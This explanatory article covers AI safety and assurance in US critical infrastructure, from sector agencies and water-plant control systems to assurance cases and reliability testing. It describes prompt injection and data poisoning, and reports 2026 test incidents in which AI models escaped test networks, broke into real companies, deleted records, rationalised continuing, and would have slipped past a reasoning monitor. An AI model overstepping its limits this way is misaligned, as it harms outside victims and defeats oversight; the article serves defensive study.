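# Safety and assurance of AI in critical infrastructure, and the federal councils that oversee it

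## Critical infrastructure and the uses of AI in it

Critical infrastructure means the systems a country cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, railways and payment networks. The companies and public bodies that operate these systems have used statistical software for many years. They now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot equipment that is about to fail, screen payments and, in some places, adjust machinery without human involvement. Mistakes in these systems can hurt people who never chose to use AI, so someone has to decide how much an AI system may do in a water plant or a bank, and what evidence is enough to allow it. In the United States, operators, state regulators and dozens of federal agencies usually share this responsibility, and since 2024 the federal government has set up, closed and replaced councils meant to bring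 them together.

### Sixteen sectors and their owners

Since shortly after the September 11 attacks in 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to ..." that losing them would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition sets a high bar, but officials struggled to apply it. According to the Congressional Research Service's policy history *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the national database grew from 160 entries to 77,069 between 2003 and 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked the states to nominate assets. The entries included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately.

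Policy has since focused more on keeping functions going, such as supplying water, and less on listing assets. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, listed 55 such functions. This approach also suits AI better, because a forecasting model is not much of an asset in itself, but a bad forecast can harm the service that relies on it.

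Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and assigns each a lead department or agency, called its Sector Risk Management Agency (SRMA). The assignments below come from the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
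| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

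President Trump ordered a review of this policy in March 2025. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026), Hinchman's testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that the administration had published no changes by May 2026. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published that July, includes the same 16 sectors.

The agency that leads a sector may not be the one that regulates it. The Treasury leads financial services, yet GAO found 15 regulations on reporting cyber incidents in that sector, from eight bodies including the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission. Across nine sectors, GAO counted 117 cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. A railway, a bank and a waterworks that buy the same AI product may therefore have to account for it to different regulators under different rules.

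*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate major models, data centers and chips as critical infrastructure, with CISA in the lead. Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, told Johnson that frontier models will probably be covered one day, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Whether or not AI becomes a seventeenth sector, its use within existing infrastructure, such as a pumping station, is a separate problem from the protection of AI as infrastructure.

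Private companies own most critical infrastructure, but their share is hard to determine. For years, officials said it was 85 percent. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, traced that figure to a 2002 national strategy that gives no source for it. A student study that Rosenzweig advised found that the share varies by sector and depends on what is counted. In Florida, private owners hold 77 percent of utilities, but the publicly owned 23 percent serve 92 percent of the population.

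Water systems are just as lopsided in size. The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). Of these, 81 percent serve 3,300 people or fewer, and together they reach only 7 percent of customers. Fewer than a tenth serve 10,000 people or more, but those reach 84 percent of customers. Big systems can afford security specialists, but a small one that buys a product with AI in it will probably have to accept many of the vendor's claims without checking them.

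### Inside a water plant

A water utility uses two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles ordinary office work such as customer billing, email and spreadsheets. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In a water system, Hinchman explains, OT tracks tank levels, turns pumps on and off, adds chemicals and adjusts pressure. An OT fault can therefore be more serious than a billing crash that delays some invoices, because it can put the wrong dose of chemicals into the water.

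Engineers use the Purdue model to describe how a plant's information technology and operational technology (OT) fit together. The model arranges the plant's equipment in levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the offices at the top. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used it to sort AI applications in the guidance on AI in OT that they wrote with agencies in several other countries. The table matches the AI uses in the guidance with examples from an imaginary water plant.

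| Purdue level | In the water plant | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Tank gauges, chlorine sensors, pumps, valves | Data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | The small industrial computer that opens a valve when a tank runs low | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | The screens on which staff watch one treatment line | Early warning of equipment trouble |
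| 3: site-wide supervision | The "historian", a database of past readings from the whole site | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Billing, email, planning | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of data from the plant |

When the water in a tank drops, a gauge at level 0 registers it. At level 1 a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs a short fixed program, starts a pump. The change appears on a screen at level 2 and is stored at level 3 in a database called a historian. Weeks later, a planner at level 4 uses a year of such records to argue for a bigger tank. The controller has to react at once, while the planner has time to think, so a wrong answer from an AI system is easier to catch near the top than near the bottom.

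The levels also provide security, since an attacker who breaks into the email server should still be unable to reach the pumps directly. That separation has weakened. Utilities want remote access to equipment scattered over a wide area, and systems that were once isolated from the internet are now connected to it, as Hinchman notes. In July 2026 intruders attacked level 1 directly. An FBI alert that month, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), described tampering with controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. At least one victim found that the program logic no longer matched across several of its sites.

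### Safety, security, resilience and assurance

People use these four words loosely, but one example can show how they differ. Suppose a valve that should close when a tank is full sticks open, and the tank overflows and water floods an electrical room. Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or the environment, whatever the cause, so this is a safety failure even though there was no attack.

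Now suppose the valve works perfectly, but an intruder logs in to its controller and closes it when it should be open. This is a failure of security, the protection against deliberate attack or misuse. It can become a safety failure within hours, because pressure falls in the pipes downstream, and the FBI warned that a loss of pressure could let untreated groundwater seep in. Mechanical testing does not protect the valve against this intruder, because the weakness is in the controller's login.

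Resilience is the ability to keep a service running through a failure or to restore it quickly. If a valve fails, it does not much matter for resilience whether rust or a hacker caused the failure, because in either case a worker may be able to drive out and turn the valve by hand.

Cyberattacks in July 2026 hit water systems in at least seven states, according to the Congressional Research Service, and CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. A targeted system did not necessarily lose service, and who carried out the attacks remained uncertain. *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that victims told the FBI about flooding and lost pressure, and that some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched their plants to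 manual operation. This resilience depended on staff who still knew how to run the plants without the computers.

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system meets stated safety and security requirements. For a valve in a plant, the evidence could include test records, a log of every change to the valve's controller, and the report of the last drill in which staff ran the plant by hand. An inspector must be able to read this evidence and challenge it, so the plant manager's feeling that the valve is fine does not count.

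Documents in this field use "safety" in different ways. CISA and ASD's ACSC use it only for physical safety in OT, and they define security through the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from freedom from unacceptable risk and is concerned with whether an AI system's actions stay within physical, legal and procedural limits. The usage here is closer to the second.

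### Predictive models, language models and agents

"AI" covers software that behaves in quite different ways. A predictive model learns from past data how some measurements relate to others, then produces a number or a category, such as tomorrow's water demand or the chance that a pump will fail this month. Its task is narrow, and the operator can measure its accuracy by comparing its predictions with what later happens.

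A large language model (LLM) takes in text, and often images, and produces a response in ordinary language. It can summarize a maintenance manual or draft an incident report. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, so the same question can produce different answers. An answer can also be fluent but made up. LLM answers are harder to score than numerical predictions, because a paragraph of troubleshooting advice can't be compared with a meter reading.

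An agent runs a model, now often a language model, in a loop. Al-Refai and colleagues divide the loop into four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a software tool, and updates its memory with the result. It repeats these steps until it meets a stopping condition. Unlike a language model used on its own, an agent may base its next five steps on a bad answer, and some of those steps may be impossible to undo.

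CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models mostly at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, which cover office systems. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

### How much authority the system has

Safety depends at least as much on what the operator lets the model do as on the type of model. A mediocre model is a hazard if it controls a valve, but only a nuisance if it writes a monthly report.

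Software that analyzes what has already happened has the least authority. A utility copies plant readings to its office network, where a model looks for anomalies or measures how well the plant ran. If the model errs, someone draws a wrong conclusion, but there is usually time to notice the mistake.

Some AI systems advise a person, who makes the decision. In hospitals, software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a radiologist judges what they are. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical industrial example of a model meant to predict generator failure 30 days ahead. Maintenance staff decide how to respond to the warning, and the main risk the guidance lists is that they replace a working part too early.

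With human approval, the software prepares an action and carries it out once a person agrees. A telephone company could run part of its network this way, with the system drafting new settings for a group of antennas and an engineer approving them. A person has to do the work of acting on advice but can approve a prepared action with one click, so agreeing becomes the easy thing to do at the end of a long shift.

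Under direct control, an AI system acts without a person approving each decision. Banks decline some card payments based on a fraud model's score before any employee has seen them. In industrial plants, some newer PLCs run small pre-trained models for jobs such as balancing loads, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. The agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before anyone in the control room notices.

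It is harder to establish how common each of these uses is than to show that it occurs. The guidance describes its examples as "established and potential" uses without marking which are which, so it shows where AI fits in a plant but not how widely it is used. In December 2024, GAO reviewed the AI risk assessments that lead agencies had prepared for their sectors, and every assessment identified uses of AI, including monitoring and surveillance. This finding places AI in all 16 sectors but does not show what share of operators use it or how much authority they give it.

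Any count of AI use would probably be too low, because managers who fill in surveys cannot report tools that staff haven't mentioned. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, use the term shadow AI for staff using a public chatbot to troubleshoot equipment or write code with no approval, log or security review.

An AI system can also have more authority in the control room than written procedures give it. Thapa and colleagues imagine a transmission company whose AI assistant only gives advice. An attacker corrupts one of the documents the assistant draws on, and during an emergency it recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like standard procedure. The human operator, who is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, may well accept the recommendation.

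## How AI can cause or worsen failures

The imagined accident at the transmission company has several causes, including the attacker and the tired operator. Companies need a way to sort such causes because different people handle different ones. DHS offered a way to sort them in April 2024, in guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure.

### The three categories in the DHS guidelines

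DHS's *Mitigating AI Risk* builds on risk assessments that the lead agencies wrote for their sectors and CISA analyzed together. It divides the risks into three categories, which Reed's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* summarizes with examples.

An attack using AI is a physical attack or cyberattack that someone plans, automates or enlarges with AI. For instance, a criminal might use a language model to write a convincing email to a plant engineer. Even an operator that owns no AI faces this risk.

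In an attack on an AI system, the attacker targets the operator's own model and may feed it misleading data, craft an input that it will misjudge, or take it offline.

Failures in design and implementation can happen without an attacker. Reed's examples are autonomy, brittleness and inscrutability. An autonomous system can act before anyone has checked its decision. A brittle system works well in familiar conditions but fails abruptly in unfamiliar ones. If a system is inscrutable, staff can't see why it produced an answer, so they don't know when to distrust it.

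The guidelines also give operators four tasks from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). "Govern" means setting policies and procedures for AI. "Map" means listing every current or proposed use of AI and the risks of each use in its particular setting. "Measure" means testing the systems repeatedly, and "manage" means spending money and staff time on the risks identified.

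Real events don't always fit these categories, though the categories are useful for dividing up work. Thapa and colleagues object that sorting attacks by whether they use AI or target it leaves out how a failure spreads. In their transmission company example, an analyst could label the corrupted document data poisoning, a supply-chain compromise or deception of an operator. None of those labels covers what happens next, when other software reuses the same wrong information, neighboring systems come under stress and recovery slows.

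An agent that does damage while pursuing its assigned task is even harder to classify. Suppose a utility tells an agent to restore a data feed from a supplier, and the agent, finding itself locked out, guesses a password and gets in. For the utility, this is a design failure, because it gave the agent a goal without setting limits. The supplier has suffered a break-in and must defend itself as it would against a criminal using AI, even though no person wanted an attack. Several companies were in the supplier's position in 2026, when models under test entered their systems.

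### From a wrong output to a loss

A wrong output causes harm only when a machine or a person acts on it. The five cases here are invented, but each shows a known way this can happen.

Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy as conditions move away from those it was trained on, and it can happen even to a model that did excellently on its tests. Suppose a power company trained its demand model before several data centers opened nearby. One hot evening the model forecasts 5,000 megawatts and customers draw 5,300. The company has scheduled too few power plants, so it buys the missing 300 megawatts for four hours, at $1,000 per megawatt-hour instead of the $50 it would have paid the day before. The mistake costs 300 × 4 × $950, or $1.14 million. If neighboring utilities have no power to spare, the company has to cut some customers off.

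Attackers can plant a mistake in a model by poisoning its training data. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every month and treats any undisputed payment as honest. A criminal group spends a few months sending itself small payments that share one unusual feature. The group doesn't dispute its own payments, so the next model learns that the feature marks honest customers. When the group later uses stolen cards for large payments with the same feature, the model lets them through. The bank's routine tests may well miss this, because the model is still just as accurate on the millions of other payments.

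An attacker can also change the model's inputs without altering the model itself. In a water plant, an AI controller might set the chlorine dose from a sensor reading. If an intruder on the plant's network made the reading slightly too high, the controller would lower the dose, which would be correct if the reading were accurate. Hours later, the plant would be sending out water with too little disinfectant, and customers would fall ill. Testing the model would not reveal the problem, but a worker could find it in minutes by checking the water with a hand-held test kit. Security researchers call this kind of manipulation evasion when it is meant to get past a detector.

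Agents that read documents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. A language model receives its own instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish between the two. Suppose a railway has an agent that reads suppliers' bulletins and updates the maintenance schedule. An attacker adds a line to a bulletin, in white text on a white page, instructing any software that reads it to mark an axle inspection as done. The agent makes the change, so mechanics working from the schedule skip the inspection, and a cracked axle stays in service until it breaks. The attacker doesn't need the railway's password because the agent already has permission to edit the schedule.

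A system that is usually right is enough to cause over-reliance, or automation bias. Suppose software at a gas pipeline sorts alarms into leaks and sensor faults and gets 199 out of 200 correct. Checking one alarm by hand takes 15 minutes, so a controller who checks them all spends 50 hours for every mistake caught. Most people would stop checking. If the software then labels a real leak as a sensor fault, the controller keeps the gas flowing, and the leaking gas could ignite.

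### When many operators depend on one system

Each of these losses starts in one company but may spread to others that use the same model, cloud provider or source of updates. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, where organizations that look independent can fail together because they share something further up the supply chain.

Suppose ten power companies each have a forecasting model that fails badly on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. If all ten companies use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the chance is 1 percent. The chance falls between these extremes if the companies have separate models but a tenth of each model's failures come from a shared cause, such as an outage at the same cloud provider.

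| Arrangement | At least one company fails on a given day | All ten fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, no shared cause | 9.6% | 1 in 100 billion billion |
| Separate models, a tenth of failures from a shared cause | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| One shared model | 1% | 1% |

The average number of failures is nearly the same in every row. When the companies share one model, failures occur on fewer days, but on each of those days they hit all ten companies. A power company that is short of electricity can buy some from its neighbors, but when all ten are short on the same evening, none has any to sell.

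The middle row is probably the most useful to an operator. Ten companies may sign contracts with ten vendors and believe they are well diversified, even though several of those vendors run on the same underlying model or in the same data center. If a shared cause is behind only a tenth of the failures, all ten will fail together about once every three years.

Sharing a model may still be worthwhile, because a large provider may run it much better than ten small utilities could run their own. But suppose the shared model is ten times as reliable as the separate ones and fails on one day in a thousand. The utilities then have far fewer failures in total, but all ten fail together about once every three years. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse ten simultaneous failures are than ten separate ones. For a billing system they may be only a little worse, but for a power grid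 they could mean a regional blackout.

Models can also together cause problems even when each one is working correctly. If many battery owners use the same software to find the cheapest hour for charging, they may all start charging in that hour and create a new peak in demand. A resulting failure can then spread through physical links, since water pumps need electricity and power plants need cooling water. Thapa and colleagues point out that a map of those links would not show the shared software.

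### The November 2026 outages

On November 13, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flight departures across the country for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001. It was the worst recent American example of shared dependence, and it involved no attacker and, according to public accounts, no AI.

The trouble began when technicians installed a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. They had tried and failed to install it on October 21. On November 13, they forced the installation through even though a flaw in a fiber optic line was making the router hard to configure, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), which covers the FAA administrator's testimony to Congress. The installation flooded the FAA's network with messages. Radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the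 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude traffic, at times on both the primary and backup lines.

The companies involved disagree about the cause. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, while the router's maker says its device "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The FAA found no indication of a cyberattack. It counted about 12,462 canceled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

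L3Harris had already completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. That record did not prevent this failure, because one bad installation could affect so much of the country. Updating an AI model that many operators share carries a similar risk. A thousand successful updates are some evidence that the next one will go well, but they don't show how far the damage would spread if it failed.

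In the same few days, Microsoft Outlook had a global outage and banks had slowdowns. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, used all three events to argue that operators should prepare for disruption whatever its cause. "People just care about the outcomes," Andersen said, giving clean drinking water as an example. He also worried that excitement over the software flaws AI is finding had drawn attention away from this older lesson. An operator that protects its AI only against attackers has prepared for just two of DHS's three categories.

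### AI models that broke into real systems during tests

The clearest evidence about agents that do harm while pursuing a task comes from cybersecurity tests in 2026. Developers often test a model by asking it to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. They switch off some safeguards to see the most the model can do. In several of these tests, models got into the systems of companies that were not part of the exercise.

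OpenAI (2026) disclosed the largest case on July 21. Its models were working on a test in a network without direct internet access when they found a previously unknown flaw in software there and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the test answers and broke in to get them. Anthropic then searched its own records, reported three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. In all four, the model was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

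The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had given the models internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In 10 of the institute's 122 runs of one challenge, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reports.

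| Models | What they did | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model | Escaped a closed test network and entered Hugging Face | Ran code on 41 production servers; downloaded four private code repositories |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk; deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 systems ran it; the model entered a security company's database |
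| An internal Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped on realizing it was real | Unauthorized access |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorized access |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the UK test | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5 | The institute found no real-world harm |

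The break-ins in the first five rows are observed harm, even though they began as tests. In the UK case, a developer rejected malicious code a model had submitted, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. None of the developers' accounts describes damage to a power, water or transport service.

OpenAI concluded that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and that containment and monitoring must keep up with what models can do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also found that its training may have made the behavior worse, because models in some training runs had earned rewards after getting around broken tools in unintended ways.

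In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was a simulation. By September, after a longer investigation, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

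In a simulated copy of that incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is wary of applying these figures to the real world. An AI monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, too, to conclude that everything was simulated.

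These results don't apply directly to a waterworks, because the models were told to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where the usual safeguards are also on. But none of Anthropic's test instructions named the systems that were off limits, and a utility could easily make the same omission when instructing a maintenance agent. The victims may not notice, either. Neither of the two companies Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion before it contacted them. These risks are a strong reason to place external limits on a model as well as give it instructions.

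### Attackers and newly found software flaws

People who intend harm can also use these models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that the company had detected and interrupted, so attacks using AI have occurred outside the laboratory.

The evidence here on AI attacks against industrial equipment comes from a test. In May 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The result is serious, but a real plant also has staff who may notice something odd and valves they can turn by hand, so we can't infer from a simulation how likely an attack on a real plant is to succeed.

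AI has also made it much faster to find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that attackers could use. In the speech that Starks covered, Andersen noted that people on social media call the result a "vulnpocalypse." The number of recorded vulnerabilities had already been rising for years before AI sped up the search, and attackers exploit only a small share of them.

Even if that small share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws can grow. If researchers record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit one in a hundred each year, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. Part of the increase in recorded flaws is still useful, because a flaw can only be fixed once somebody knows about it. How useful it is depends on who has to install the fix. An office can update its laptops overnight, but a plant that runs around the clock may have few chances to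 test new software and may depend on equipment too old to update. Its staff need to know which of the recorded flaws are in their own equipment and within an attacker's reach, and they can't learn that from the total.

### Unapproved tools at work

An operator can only check the AI systems it knows about. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (*From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026) interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the organizations reported that staff were using AI tools without approval. One manager guessed that "close to 80 or 90%" of people were doing so. The users included administrators with special access to computer systems.

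The one organization that reported none credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. That may be right, but other participants mentioned people working from home or on site, possibly using AI on their own devices. A company that blocks a website on its network can't see what happens on a private phone.

The interviewees described people asking chatbots for help, but gave no evidence of unapproved agents or of use in safety-critical work. The researchers also found no major incidents, though managers can report only the ones they have heard about.

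The study identifies three ways in which the practice weakens security. Staff send company data outside the systems meant to protect it. Software the company approved years ago gains AI features that nobody has assessed. Staff also leave no record of what they asked an AI system or how they used the answer. For example, if a technician copies a wrong pump setting from a chatbot into a maintenance procedure and the pump fails six months later, investigators will find the setting in the procedure under the technician's name, with no sign that it came from a chatbot.

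## What evidence can show that an AI system is safe enough

A utility has to judge a new AI system before switching it on, when there is no damage to work backward from, as there would be after a pump breaks. It can run tests, study past emergencies and hire outsiders to check its work, but each of these gives evidence on a narrower question than whether the system is safe enough.

An invented example from the power grid shows the difficulty. When customers draw more electricity than power plants can supply, the grid operator may have to disconnect some customers, a step called load shedding. If nobody does this in time, generators start shutting down to avoid damage, and a whole region can lose power. Automatic relays handle emergencies that unfold in seconds. Suppose a utility buys an AI system for slower emergencies. It recommends which circuits to disconnect and for how long, and a person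 in the control room decides.

### Risk assessments, tests and audits

In a risk assessment, engineers work out what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. They might estimate that an AI system fails to recommend a necessary power cut in one emergency out of 1,000, leaving 2 million customers without power for a day. They might also estimate that it recommends an unnecessary cut in one emergency out of 20, leaving 10,000 customers without power for a day. Multiplying chance by harm gives an average of 2,000 customer-days without power per emergency for missed cuts and 500 for unnecessary ones, so the engineers should worry more about missed cuts, even though they are rarer.

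That conclusion is only as reliable as the figure of one in 1,000, which at this stage is probably a guess. The assessment also leaves out any hazard nobody thought of. Many assessments don't reach the multiplication at all. GAO found in 2024 that none of the lead agencies' AI assessments had fully measured both likelihood and harm.

Engineers test an AI system by giving it a situation and comparing its answer with the right one. A single bad recommendation proves that the system has a fault. Good results are weaker evidence of safety because they cover only the situations the engineers chose. Experts may also disagree about the right answer in some of those situations.

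In an audit, someone from outside the project compares records with a rule or a standard. An auditor might find that a utility ran only 150 of the 200 tests it reported, or that nobody approved the last software update. A clean audit shows that the utility followed its procedures, but the procedures may still be poor. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) makes this point about certificates under international AI standards, which show that a company followed the right process but not whether a particular system should run in a particular place. Saparning adds that vendors often commission the audits of their own products, and that the results are not binding.

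### An assurance case for load shedding

An assurance case is a structured argument, with explicit assumptions, that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. It produces no new evidence, but to make one, the utility must write down why it thinks the test results, proofs and drills together show that the system is safe.

For the load-shedding system, the main claim could be that version 3, used by trained staff in this utility's control room, makes load shedding at least as safe as the written procedure it replaces. This claim can be checked, unlike "the system is safe", because it specifies a version, a place and something to compare the system with. Four sub-claims support it.

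| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends cutting enough power | It did so in replays of 12 past emergencies and in 3,000 simulated ones | The simulator behaves like the real grid |
| It never recommends cutting off a hospital | A mathematical proof that the software removes every circuit on a protected list | The list is complete and up to date |
| Its advice arrives in time | Every answer took less than 10 seconds in tests on a busy network | The network stays up in an emergency |
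| Staff reject bad advice | Operators rejected 57 of 60 deliberately wrong recommendations in drills | A real emergency resembles the drills |

A reviewer could undermine this argument, which looks fairly convincing, by asking how the staff recognize bad advice. They compare it with the readings on their screens, which come from the same sensors, over the same network, as the ones the AI system uses. If a broken link freezes the readings from a substation, or an attacker alters them, the system recommends the wrong circuits and its advice appears consistent with what the staff see. In the drills, trainers paired wrong advice with correct readings, so the 57 rejections don't show whether staff would reject bad advice when the readings are also wrong.

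The objection defeats the main claim as well as the fourth sub-claim, because the utility was relying on its staff to catch whatever the other evidence had missed. The utility could repair the case by sending the control room a second set of readings over a separate network, and then running new drills with corrupted data. It could also narrow the claim to emergencies in which the second set is available.

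The table also lacks a row for the time an organization takes to contain a failure after detecting it. Thapa and colleagues include this time among their criteria for deploying AI, and no accuracy test measures it. The utility would need evidence that its staff can stop using the AI system during an emergency and go back to the written procedure.

### Do assurance cases encourage people to fool themselves?

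In practice, a flaw like the one in this example might be missed, because the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. She would rather have engineers search for ways the system could cause an accident.

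The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft supports this criticism. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, but an official inquiry concluded in 2009 that the people preparing the case had missed the danger that destroyed the plane. The inquiry also concluded that they had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying.

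The inquiry still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that concentrated on risks, and it suggested calling them "risk cases". Defenders of the method also reply that bias affects every kind of evidence, since a test designer can choose easy tests and an auditor can ask easy questions. An assurance case at least lays out the reasoning for opponents to attack, and its authors can list objections in the document and show how they answered each one.

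Few controlled studies compare assurance cases with other methods, so the argument rests mostly on experience and a few accidents. The criticism seems right when a vendor writes the case and a busy customer skims it. It is much weaker when an independent reviewer is paid to look for flaws in the case and has the time and access to find them. Few small water systems could afford such a reviewer, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to provide one.

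### How many successes are enough?

The first sub-claim relied on thousands of simulated emergencies. To judge whether that is a lot, engineers treat failure as a matter of chance, even for software that always gives the same answer to the same input. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that software failures often depend on conditions that are hard to observe or reproduce. The fault is there all along, but engineers treat failure as chance because nobody knows when the conditions that trigger it will occur.

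Suppose the system fails in any one trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result tells us nothing about the next. The chance of success in a single trial is 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that number is very small and the system nevertheless succeeds n times, we have good reason to think its failure rate is below p. By convention, "very small" means 5 percent or less, which gives

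(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by p.

The 95 percent confidence in this result means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing such a test. People easily misread it as a 95 percent chance that the system is good enough.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how low their failure rate must be. The table shows the levels for functions needed no more than once a year, with the number of trials it takes to rule out a failure rate at or above each level's upper limit.

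| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure when needed | Trials without failure | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 month |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 months |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 82 years |

Each step up in safety integrity level (SIL) takes ten times as much testing. Passing 2,995 trials would not by itself qualify an AI model for SIL 3, because the level applies to the whole safety function, including its sensors and switches, and the standard also covers how engineers develop the software.

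For functions that work continuously, the standard sets hourly failure rates instead. SIL 4 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine. A thousand machines could do it in 34 years, which is why developers of driverless cars often count the miles driven by whole fleets.

These calculations assume that no trial fails. If the load-shedding system fails once, the utility needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995 to rule out the same failure rate. If engineers then fix the fault, the software is a new version, and strictly speaking its trial count starts again at zero.

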